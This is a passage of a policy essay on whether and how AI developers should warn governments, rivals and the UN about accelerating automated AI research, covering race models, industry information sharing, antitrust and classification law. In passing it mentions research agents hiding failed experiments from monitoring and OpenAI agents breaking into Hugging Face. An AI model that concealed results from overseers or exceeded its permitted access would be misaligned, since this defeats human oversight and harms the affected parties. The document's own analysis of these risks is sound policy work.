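Triolo's first condition is a practical obstacle here too. The US government cannot tell China about a speed-up it doesn't know about, and no federal law requires a company to report one. Chinese developers would also need to report to their government, or the exchange would go in only one direction.

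Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions by AI (Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). This shows that the leaders can agree on a principle about AI, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A promise to slow down AI research would be worth little without a way to check that both sides were keeping it.

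### Warning everyone at the Security Council

A holder can also warn allies and rivals together. On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio briefed the UN Security Council. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that the briefing came amid warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves. Bengio told members that the dangers were "real and imminent".

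Amodei asked for common testing standards, better verification and international mechanisms for reporting serious safety incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation. But the United States opposed a global regulator, and its representative, Michael Kratsios, wanted international work to focus on sharing best practices. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

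A public briefing of this kind creates common knowledge, which private warnings to the same governments would not. The Council is also one of the few places where a company can address a rival government openly with its own government present.

The UN Security Council is a poor place to present evidence, however. A company cannot show trade secrets to 15 member states, and diplomats have no quick way to check a claim about research speed. The Council also cannot easily act on what it hears, because the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a binding resolution. The American position in September makes such a resolution on AI development very unlikely. A briefing there would therefore work best as the public part of a graded disclosure, with technical institutes receiving the evidence separately.

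### Whether a warning would reassure a rival or provoke it

One reason to tell China directly is that it may find out anyway. If its intelligence services learned from a stolen document that an American company had automated most of its research, Chinese leaders might assume that Washington was hiding a plan to use the lead against them. An official message could correct that assumption and propose a joint response. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that dialogue could help both countries understand the risks and build confidence, though he doubts they can agree on much more.

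The same message could also persuade China that it is losing. It might then spend more, put fewer checks on its own developers or try harder to steal the model. In formal models of technology races between companies or states, knowing a competitor's position can, under some conditions, make everyone less careful. China might also turn to sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that a state would try to disable a rival's AI project, for example by attacking its data centres, if the project seemed likely to give the rival dominance.

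The United States faced a version of this choice with the atomic bomb. Britain had been a wartime partner in the project, but President Harry Truman mentioned it to Joseph Stalin only on 24 July 1945, at the Potsdam conference. He said that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, without calling it atomic or proposing any way to control it. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies. Marshal Georgy Zhukov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin decided that evening to have Soviet scientists speed up their work. Stalin might have done this whatever Truman said, but Truman's hint that the United States was ahead gave him no reason to hold back.

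The more a warning adds to METR's public estimate, the more it could provoke China today. News that a second American company has found something similar would reveal very little, and could be useful if it came with a proposal. News of a model that can do all of a company's research unaided would be much more dangerous, so the company should secure the model first, and the message should contain the conclusion but none of the techniques.

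Reassurance also has to be believable, and American policy has made this difficult. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Trump administration moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, and Bessent argued that American laboratories had to preserve their lead. Both positions may have good security reasons behind them, but a Chinese official who heard from the same government that AI research was becoming dangerously fast could reasonably suspect a trick to slow China down.

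A warning to China would be more convincing if the United States also offered to give something up. The US government could say that the company will pause a particular training run for 60 days, let inspectors from a country both sides accept confirm the pause, and ask China to do the same with a comparable run. If China refused, the United States would have lost 60 days on one run and learned something about China's intentions. An administration unwilling to make any such offer has less reason to warn China privately, and could let Beijing learn the conclusion when the public does. UK AISI should hear sooner, on the same day as CAISI, because it can start checking the evidence immediately.

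## Telling other AI developers

Rival developers are best placed to check a claim of faster research, but they are also the most likely to respond by speeding up. The effect of warning them depends heavily on what the warning contains. A company whose research has doubled in pace could tell its rivals that the hazard exists, how far ahead it is, or how it achieved the speedup.

| Message | Invented example | How it helps rivals protect themselves | How it could spur them to race |
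|---|---|---|---|
| "This hazard exists" | Research agents hid failed experiments, and normal monitoring missed it | They can look for the same fault in their own systems | Very little, unless the hazard reveals a breakthrough |
| "We are this far ahead" | An unreleased model is a year ahead of anything on the market | Hardly at all | Strongly if they are close behind; it may discourage them if they are far behind |
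| "This is how we did it" | The training technique behind the speed-up | Only if the technique is a safeguard | It gives them the means to go faster |

When a developer warns of a hazard by saying "Our model can now do all of our research unaided", rivals also learn that the goal is reachable and that someone else has reached it. The sender can reveal less by describing the fault and how to test for it, and leaving out the model's scores.

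Sharing a technique can also remove a rival's reason for restraint. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a theoretical paper about states, finds that a moderately hostile competitor does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Helping a rival catch up could therefore be harmful even if the rival doesn't want to race. *The IAEA Solution* describes a more hopeful arrangement, in which the leader shares other discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Sharing is useful there because the leader gets that agreement in return, which it would not get by giving the technique away in a warning.

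### How knowing more can make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to study how telling rivals "we are this far ahead" affects a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

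A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. When *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others are doing. With two teams, the result depends on what they know:

- **Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own.** Both teams choose a safety level of *µ*/2*e*, or 1 if that is lower.
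- **Each team knows only its own capability.** A team with capability *x* chooses *x*/(*e* + 1), again up to 1. Weak teams take the most risk because they expect to be behind.
- **Both teams know both capabilities.** The leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to 1. A leader with a close rival has to cut its precautions until the rival no longer gains by cutting further.

The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

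| *µ* | *e* | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Suppose that, in the top row, one team has a capability of 1.5 and the other 1.4. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.75 and wins, with a 25% chance of disaster. If they then learn how close they are, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. But if the weaker team's capability were 0.4, learning the gap would let the leader choose complete safety. On average in the top row, the danger this information adds to close races outweighs the safety it adds to lopsided ones.

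The bottom row shows the opposite. Both teams are fairly weak there, so without information each takes large risks for fear of being behind. When they know each other's capabilities, any leader that is at least 0.5 ahead can choose complete safety without falling behind.

With five teams instead of two, the 42% in the top row rises to 67%, because another team is more likely to be close behind the leader.

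### When knowing more makes it safer

In that model the team with the higher score always wins, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A state whose score is *d* higher than its rival's wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when *m* is 6 and 99% when *m* is 50.

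When decisiveness is low, cutting safety barely improves a state's chances, so states have little reason to do it even in a close race. Public knowledge of capabilities then lowers the risk, since a state that is far behind can see that racing is pointless. When decisiveness is high and the rivals are hostile, public knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy, because a state that learns it is close behind can win by cutting corners on safety. In one worked example, the switch comes at a decisiveness of *m* = 6. That number has no real-world unit, so nobody can directly measure whether AI development is above or below it.

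Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest looking at how sure the competitors are about how to succeed. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long a bomb would take, and it greatly increased its spending.

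This is a problem for anyone sending an acceleration warning. The warning may persuade rivals that automated research works and will soon produce results, which makes the race look more decisive to them. It may also show them how far behind they are. According to the model, the worst time to reveal a small lead is when the race looks decisive.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also compare two episodes from the Cold War. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, hoping the United States would give up competing. The United States believed it was behind and built more missiles instead. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, launched in October 1957, was instead a real demonstration to a close rival, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not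 test it, and both countries had many other reasons to compete. Still, the missile case is a good argument against boasting to rivals. Claiming an exaggerated lead can frighten them into racing, and without evidence the claim may not convince them that they have already lost.

### How well the models fit today's developers

Precautions do take time, as Anthropic's six-week training delay and OpenAI's pauses show. It is also reasonable to assume that developers know their own capabilities better than their rivals'. The column of zeros in the table is therefore irrelevant to them, because a company that tests its models cannot choose not to know the results.

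The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster doesn't fit AI development well, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before anyone had won the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a race in which the loser's precautions matter, and find that the risk rises because each side bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. The "winner takes all" assumption is also doubtful today, when several companies earn large revenues from competing models, but it would become more realistic if one of them fully automated its research.

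Both models also fix each competitor's capability in advance, although real developers can increase theirs by buying chips, hiring researchers or learning from a leak. In the models, competitors choose their precautions once and cannot make agreements. Real companies deal with one another for years and can respond to a competitor's restraint by showing restraint themselves, as far as competition law allows.

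Some information about capabilities is already public. Besides METR's estimate for Anthropic, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes similar but less alarming evidence that OpenAI published in November. These figures show how quickly each company is improving, not how far ahead it is. A company's exact position relative to its rivals is still partly secret, and the models' results are good reasons to leave it out of a warning.

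### Whether opening internal models would calm the race

A proposal called internal model transparency would go in the opposite direction. Once a developer started using a model internally, it would have to let researchers at other developers use it too. The argument has three premises:

1. Companies automate AI research largely to get a better research tool than their rivals have.
2. If they had to share the tool, they would invest less in building it, because they could use someone else's.
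3. A regulator could enforce the sharing.

If all three are true, research automation would slow down without anyone having to order it. Some evidence supports the first premise. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after OpenAI's staff used Anthropic's coding tool, which suggests that Anthropic saw an advantage in keeping the tool from a competitor. Routine access would also let rival safety teams find faults in a model before it caused an incident. The proposal is much narrower than publishing all research, since rivals could use the finished model but would not learn how to make it.

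The best objection to making developers share their coding models with rivals is that lagging companies would get a better research tool immediately, while any drop in investment would come later. More companies would then be close to the lead. Coding models are also valuable products in their own right, so developers would keep improving them even if they had to share them. And a company could technically obey the rule while offering rivals a weakened version or charging an absurd price.

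In Armstrong and colleagues' model, sharing the best tool makes losing less harmful, which lowers *e*, but it also narrows the differences in capability, which lowers *µ*. When everyone knows everyone's capabilities, the risk depends only on the ratio of *µ* to *e*, so halving both leaves it at 42%, as the top and bottom rows of the table show. Sharing therefore makes the race safer only if it reduces the harm of losing by a larger proportion than it narrows the gaps. The disagreement depends on whether it does, and the proposal's supporters have no measurements that show this. It would be sensible to try sharing first with safety researchers at rival companies, who could look for faults without using the tool to build a competitor.

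Routine reports about internal models are a milder option. Charnock and colleagues argue that when competitors publicly show better practices, developers may improve their own to be seen as the best in the industry. Competing over practices seems healthier than competing over speed, and a report on monitoring can encourage it without revealing how far ahead the company is.

### The Frontier Model Forum

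Developers already have a private channel for some warnings. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes:

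- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- **Threats**, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model.
- **Capabilities of concern**, which could cause large-scale harm. Examples include help with biological weapons, offensive hacking and "model autonomy".

A model's ability to do AI research unaided could count as a capability of concern because of the autonomy involved. A doubling in the pace of research is less likely to qualify, since pace is not a capability and people may still be directing the work. The agreement is therefore much better suited to warning other developers that a hazard exists than to telling them how far ahead a developer is.

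Recipients may use the information only for safety and security purposes, such as evaluating models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. This rule should stop a company from using a rival's technique in its next training run, but it would be hard to enforce if the warning only persuaded executives to move faster. A commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how members enforce it.

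In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. By April, they were also sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese companies that trained their models on the outputs of American ones, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Detecting this has a security purpose, but it also protects the members' profits.

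The Forum's main gap is that SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are not members. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies, but a warning sent through it today would miss some of the most important competitors. Nor would it automatically reach a government. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are planning a separate standards body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by early 2027. Its model is FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

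### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer can slow down on its own, but competitors who agree to slow down together could look like a cartel restricting output. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, sharing vulnerabilities, malicious uses and incident reports resembles sharing cybersecurity information, which US authorities said in 2014 was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Talks about capabilities, investment in training, release dates or the pace of innovation carry more legal risk.

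Warning rivals about a hazard is fairly safe legally. Telling them in detail how far ahead the company is carries more risk, and asking them to slow down in return is riskier still. Developers that want to agree on a slowdown need legal advice before they meet, however good their reasons.

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an exemption from competition law. The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also reports that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to do so. OpenAI's and Amodei's positions are compatible if OpenAI was referring to talks about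 hazards and Amodei also wanted to coordinate a slower pace.

Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, a smaller developer, objected that a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules behind a waiver. His concern is reasonable, because a safety threshold agreed on by the leading companies could also keep out new competitors.

Companies have little official guidance on collaborating with competitors. The government withdrew its general guidelines in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, finds that existing laws protecting joint research would only partly cover a slowdown agreement. Companies can ask the Justice Department how it would treat a specific plan, but a favourable answer would not stop private lawsuits. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition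 Technology Q3 2026 Update* notes that a new case accuses leading developers of coordinating to slow progress.

A developer that wants everyone to slow down could instead ask the government to require it. Companies that obey a law are not making an agreement with one another, and the law would also cover competitors that had refused to join.

### Spectre and Meltdown

The processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown are a useful precedent for telling companies before governments. They affected most modern computers and let a malicious program read protected data, such as passwords. Google's security researchers told the chip makers Intel, AMD and ARM in June 2017 and gave them 90 days to fix the problem, but the work took longer. TechRadar's *US lawmakers grill Intel and company over the handling of Meltdown* reports that Google, the three chip makers, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft kept the flaws secret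 while they prepared fixes. The companies planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018, but the news leaked about a week early.

Intel did not notify the US government's computer emergency team of the Meltdown and Spectre flaws before they leaked, according to letters that other technology companies sent to Congress, described in ITPro's *Intel didn’t warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public*. Intel explained that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws. At a Senate hearing in July, the committee's chairman, John Thune, said that only IBM had reported contacting the government before the public found out, according to MeriTalk. No manufacturer had asked for help from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to such flaws. On the day the news broke, CERT/CC advised people to replace their processors, but it soon had to change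 its advice to installing software updates.

Intel had reportedly told some customers, including Chinese companies, before it told the US government. Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018) reports that senators worried about foreign governments learning of such flaws before American officials did. Senator Maggie Hassan suggested requiring the government's equipment suppliers to report flaws promptly. Companies outside the group complained about late notice. In a letter quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018), Thune and Representative Greg Walden warned that it can greatly increase the risk for companies that need to test a fix thoroughly before using it.

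It was still sensible to tell the chip makers first, because only they could fix their processors, but it was a mistake to leave out almost everyone else who would have to respond. A company that warns its rivals about accelerating research has less reason to wait a long time before telling others, because its rivals have no patch to write. Within a week or two, they can measure their own speed-up, check their monitoring and tighten security around their models.

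The company should send CAISI and UK AISI the same warning on the same day, and include developers outside the Frontier Model Forum unless there is a specific reason not to trust them. It also has to consider ownership ties between developers. Amazon, for example, both competes with Anthropic and owns shares in it. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, a private warning to Amazon could contain inside information, so Anthropic's lawyers would need to see it first.

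## When a warning becomes classified

If a company sends CAISI and UK AISI the same warning on the same day, the US government might tell it a week later that its findings are now classified. Whether the government can classify them depends mostly on who produced them. Officials can classify their own evaluation of a company's model, but they have no general power to classify what the company learned from its own research. The exceptions are narrow, and a company can also sign a contract that gives up much of its freedom to disclose its findings.

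### The ownership or control test

When a government classifies information, it legally restricts access to people it has cleared. American classification rests almost entirely on presidential orders, with nuclear weapons as the main exception, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*.

The current order is Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in December 2009. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the system, confirmed in August 2026 that it still defines the rules, in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). The order's text, in the White House's *Classified National Security Information*, sets four conditions:

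1. An official with the authority to classify makes the decision.
2. The government owns or controls the information, produced it, or had someone produce it.
3. The information falls into one of eight categories, including "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security".
4. The official can describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably cause.

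An acceleration warning could easily meet the third and fourth conditions. The second condition protects a company. Data a developer collects about its own research, at its own expense, does not belong to the government, and emailing a copy to CAISI does not change that. The order does not define "control", which leaves some doubt about whether the government controls CAISI's copy. But under the federal rules for contractors that handle secrets, information a company develops on its own can be classified only if it incorporates classified information the company had already received, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it.

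Several developers are now government contractors. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to deploy AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. A study of research speed that the Pentagon paid for would pass the test, though the agreements don't make everything these companies write government property. A contractor that believes a document it has written needs classifying must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. A cautious company lawyer could therefore start the process without any official asking for it.

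### Laws that reach private information

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts nuclear data regardless of who owns it. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on producing plutonium and enriched uranium or using them to generate energy, unless the government has released the data. A private physicist's calculation can therefore be "Restricted Data" from the moment she makes it, which is why lawyers call such information "born secret". The Act doesn't cover the speed of AI research, but a company that illustrated its warning with a warhead design by its model might create Restricted Data by accident, so it should leave such examples out.

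The government tested this power in 1979, when it asked a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had written it from unclassified sources. A federal judge blocked publication in March, but the government dropped *United States v. The Progressive* in September after a newspaper printed similar information from someone else. No appeals court decided whether the government may suppress privately produced information. The government would have a weaker case against a memo about AI research, because no comparable statute covers AI and American courts demand a very strong reason for blocking publication in advance.

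The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers patent applications, including those for inventions in which the government has no stake. If an agency head thinks publishing an application would harm national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. Each order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it, and deliberate disclosure can lead to two years in prison. The training technique behind a speed-up might be an invention, though a warning is not. A developer can avoid the Act by not applying for a patent, and it has a commercial reason not to apply, because patents are public.

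Export controls can also restrict private technology. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) mentions an export-control order that shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days in the summer of 2026. Such controls can stop a company from sending certain technical data abroad or showing it to its own foreign employees. They might block a technical appendix meant for UK AISI but still let the company share its conclusion.

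A contract can go further than any of these laws. A company might accept nondisclosure terms in return for intelligence briefings or access to government experts, and courts can enforce such promises even when the information is not secret. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer, Frank Snepp, hand over the profits from a book he had published without the review he had agreed to, although the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. Before signing, a company should check whether the terms cover only what the government supplies or also its own results.

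### Trade secrets and confidential filings

Officials and executives use "confidential" for several kinds of secrecy with quite different effects.

| Kind of secrecy | Who imposes it | Who has to keep quiet | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | An authorised official | Anyone the government has cleared to see the information | The government |
| Trade secrecy | The company | Its staff and partners, and officials who receive the secret | The company |
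| Confidential filing | A statute or an agency's rules | The agency | Usually the company; sometimes the law requires publication later |

Anthropic began its share sale with a confidential filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which it disclosed on 2 June 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026). Regulators could review the papers in private, but the prospectus later became public. The reports California requires under SB 53 are confidential in a similar sense, since the company can still publish its own copy.

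A government report can also be restricted without being classified. The government calls some of this material "controlled unclassified information", which includes sensitive information that contractors create or hold on its behalf. Contractors often struggle to tell what counts, according to Mondaq's *New ISOO Guidance Directs Federal Agencies To Provide More CUI Guidance*. In September, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) told agencies to specify this in their contracts.

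### One warning in three versions

Suppose a developer finds that its research is going 2.5 times as fast as before. The finding could appear in three documents.

| Document | Does it pass the ownership or control test? | Can the government classify it? | What the company can still publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company memo based on internal data | No | No, unless it draws on classified information or the government acquires an interest in it | The whole memo |
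| CAISI's evaluation of the same model | Yes, because CAISI produced it | Yes, if an official can describe the damage | Its own figures, but not CAISI's |
| Government report combining the memo, the evaluation and intelligence about a Chinese project | Yes, because the government produced it | Yes, in whole or in part | The original memo |

The memo and the evaluation might both contain the figure 2.5, which would then be secret in one document and public in the other.

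The combined report is harder to handle. Officials have to mark which portions are classified, so the company's paragraphs should normally stay unclassified. But the order also lets officials classify a compilation of harmless facts if together they reveal something new and damaging. For example, the speed-ups at three developers and chip delivery dates might together reveal when the United States expects to automate AI research completely. Anyone who later summarises the classified parts must carry over their markings.

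An engineer with a security clearance who has read the combined report knows the figure from two sources. If she mentions it in an interview, she may have to prove that she got it from the company's data. The company should finish and date its memo before it meets officials, and store it separately from anything classified. Someone who has never seen the government's version should write the public summary. The company can also ask officials to put the classified material in a separate annex, which the order requires "whenever practicable" if only a small part of a document is classified.

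### The 2026 order on cyber capabilities

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, directly applies classification to AI evaluation, but only for cyber capabilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for these capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, makes that determination. He must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, helps with the wider programme but is not among those he must consult.

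The order also created a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model qualifies, help choose "trusted partners" for early access, and give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners". That release could come before the public one, though press accounts often describe the period as 30 days before public release. Access timed to either release would not help much with acceleration, which can happen long before any release.

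The order expressly avoids creating a mandatory licence, and Just Security notes that it cites no statute that would permit one. Breaking Defense (2026) nevertheless argues that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessments. The agency can test any model it can obtain, but nothing in the order lets it demand an unreleased one. In August, its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

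The secrecy extends beyond the benchmarks. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is also classified. The order did not classify the voluntary framework, but a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October.

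Sources described parts of the framework to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that during the review, companies would have to limit employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed access logs. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" capabilities.

Officials also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of them. In June, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House asking for publication to resume where possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August, Democratic representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department to justify the instruction.

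An official who keeps something unpublished without classifying it does not have to describe any damage to national security. Journalists can still request unclassified documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but the classification system's appeal procedures do not apply.

### What a similar process for acceleration would hide

Classifying a test for acceleration could hide its questions, its threshold, each company's result and the date a company crossed the threshold. Keeping the questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass. The questions in a cyber test might also teach attackers something, but a test of how well a model designs experiments carries much less of that risk.

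There is little reason to hide the threshold. De Mooy notes that export-control rules have long included public limits, such as encryption key lengths, so that companies know their obligations while the government's assessment methods stay secret. An acceleration threshold could work the same way, and Anthropic has already published its own: a doubling of the pace of progress. If the government's number were secret, nobody outside government could tell whether officials considered METR's estimate of 1.9 alarming or acceptable. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, raises a similar concern about the cyber order, which does not specify what determines the threshold or how much the public will learn.

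Results are more sensitive, since thieves would learn where to look from a very high one. But secret results could leave a public error uncorrected. For example, METR might publish an estimate of 1.9 for a company while CAISI, with better data, had a classified estimate of 2.6. A reasonable compromise would be to classify the test questions and research techniques, publish the threshold, and announce within 30 days that a company had crossed it.

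### Secrecy in the Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb project is the best-known case of a government keeping a decisive technology secret. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator, led a committee investigating waste in military spending. His staff asked about a large plant in Washington state. On 17 June the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told Truman by phone that the plant belonged to an important secret project, and Truman dropped the inquiry.

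Most members of Congress voted to fund the bomb without knowing it. As costs rose, Stimson and his colleagues briefed three House leaders on 18 February 1944 and four senators that June, and these seven helped get the funding approved without awkward questions. The arrangement resembled limited notification, but no law required the briefings.

Truman became vice president in January 1945 and president on 12 April, when Franklin Roosevelt died. He received his first full briefing on the atomic bomb on 25 April, 82 days before the first test and 103 days before the bombing of Hiroshima. By then, officials were already planning its use.

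Roosevelt had also made secret promises to Britain. In the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943, he and Winston Churchill agreed that their countries would work together on the bomb and that neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent. At Hyde Park in September 1944, they agreed to continue full cooperation after the war until both sides decided to end it.

Until Hiroshima, the Manhattan Project was close to a deep secret, one whose existence outsiders do not suspect, although Soviet spies had found out about it. On 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing, the US government published the Smyth Report, a long account by the physicist Henry Smyth. It explained the general science and how the project was organised but left out the bomb's design. The project then became a shallow secret, because readers knew that the government was withholding something. The report also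 showed scientists what they could discuss. Critics complained that it helped the Soviet Union, where a translation soon appeared.

Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Truman signed on 1 August. It created the category of restricted data and largely ended the sharing of atomic information with Britain. Most legislators had never heard of the Quebec Agreement. Churchill later said that Senator Brien McMahon, the Act's sponsor, told him there would have been no such law if McMahon had seen the agreement. That explanation may be too simple, because news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had also made Congress less willing to share. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. Close cooperation resumed only in 1958.

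A secret American promise to give UK AISI early data on acceleration could fail in the same way if Congress banned such sharing without knowing about the promise. Other parts of the case apply less well. The Manhattan Project was a wartime government programme, whereas AI research is speeding up inside private companies and METR has already published an estimate. A government could no longer hide the general trend, but it might hide a sudden breakthrough at one company for a while.

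### What classification protects and what it costs

The argument for classifying a warning is strongest when it contains the techniques behind a speed-up, which a thief or a rival could copy. Classification protects these details with criminal penalties, background checks and secure buildings, which are more effective than a company's ordinary confidentiality agreements. It also lets officials combine the company's evidence with intelligence, such as signs that a foreign state is trying to steal a particular model. If the warning also describes dangerous cyber or biological capabilities, secrecy can reduce the risk of misuse.

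The conclusion that research has sped up is much less useful to a thief, and classifying it would have serious drawbacks. For example, few of the people who questioned METR's estimate could have examined a classified one. Budd argues similarly in his letter that open findings help later researchers and the wider research community.

Some of the people best able to check an evaluation might work for the company that built the model. But frontier developers employ many foreign citizens, who can rarely get an American security clearance, so the researchers who trained a model could be unable to read the government's assessment of it. Allies are also restricted, since the US can share classified information with Britain only with approval. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that allies outside the process would have to guess how the administration planned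 to carry out even the unclassified framework.

Staff who do have clearances take on a personal risk. If they disclose classified information, even through negligence, the order lets the government suspend or dismiss its own employees and withdraw access from contractors' staff. Disclosure can also lead to prison under criminal law. An engineer who thinks a classified warning understates the danger could still complain through authorised channels, but could not explain the problem to a journalist or an uncleared colleague.

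### The ban on classifying to hide mistakes

The executive order forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. If CAISI missed a dangerous speed-up for six months, officials could not lawfully classify its evaluation just to hide the failure.

The ban depends on the official's purpose, which is hard to prove. An official can nearly always describe some damage that disclosing an AI evaluation might cause, and the same page may contain both a real secret and an embarrassing mistake. People authorised to see the information may challenge its classification, and the order protects them from retaliation, but outsiders often cannot know there is anything to challenge. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

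An older case shows the problem, though it concerned the government's right to withhold evidence from a court, not this ban. In 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The air force refused to hand over its accident report because the plane had been testing secret equipment, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. A victim's daughter obtained the report in 2000. It described poor maintenance and gave no details of the secret equipment. Judges who later reviewed the case still refused to call the government's claim a fraud, because even ordinary facts about the flight might have seemed sensitive at the time.

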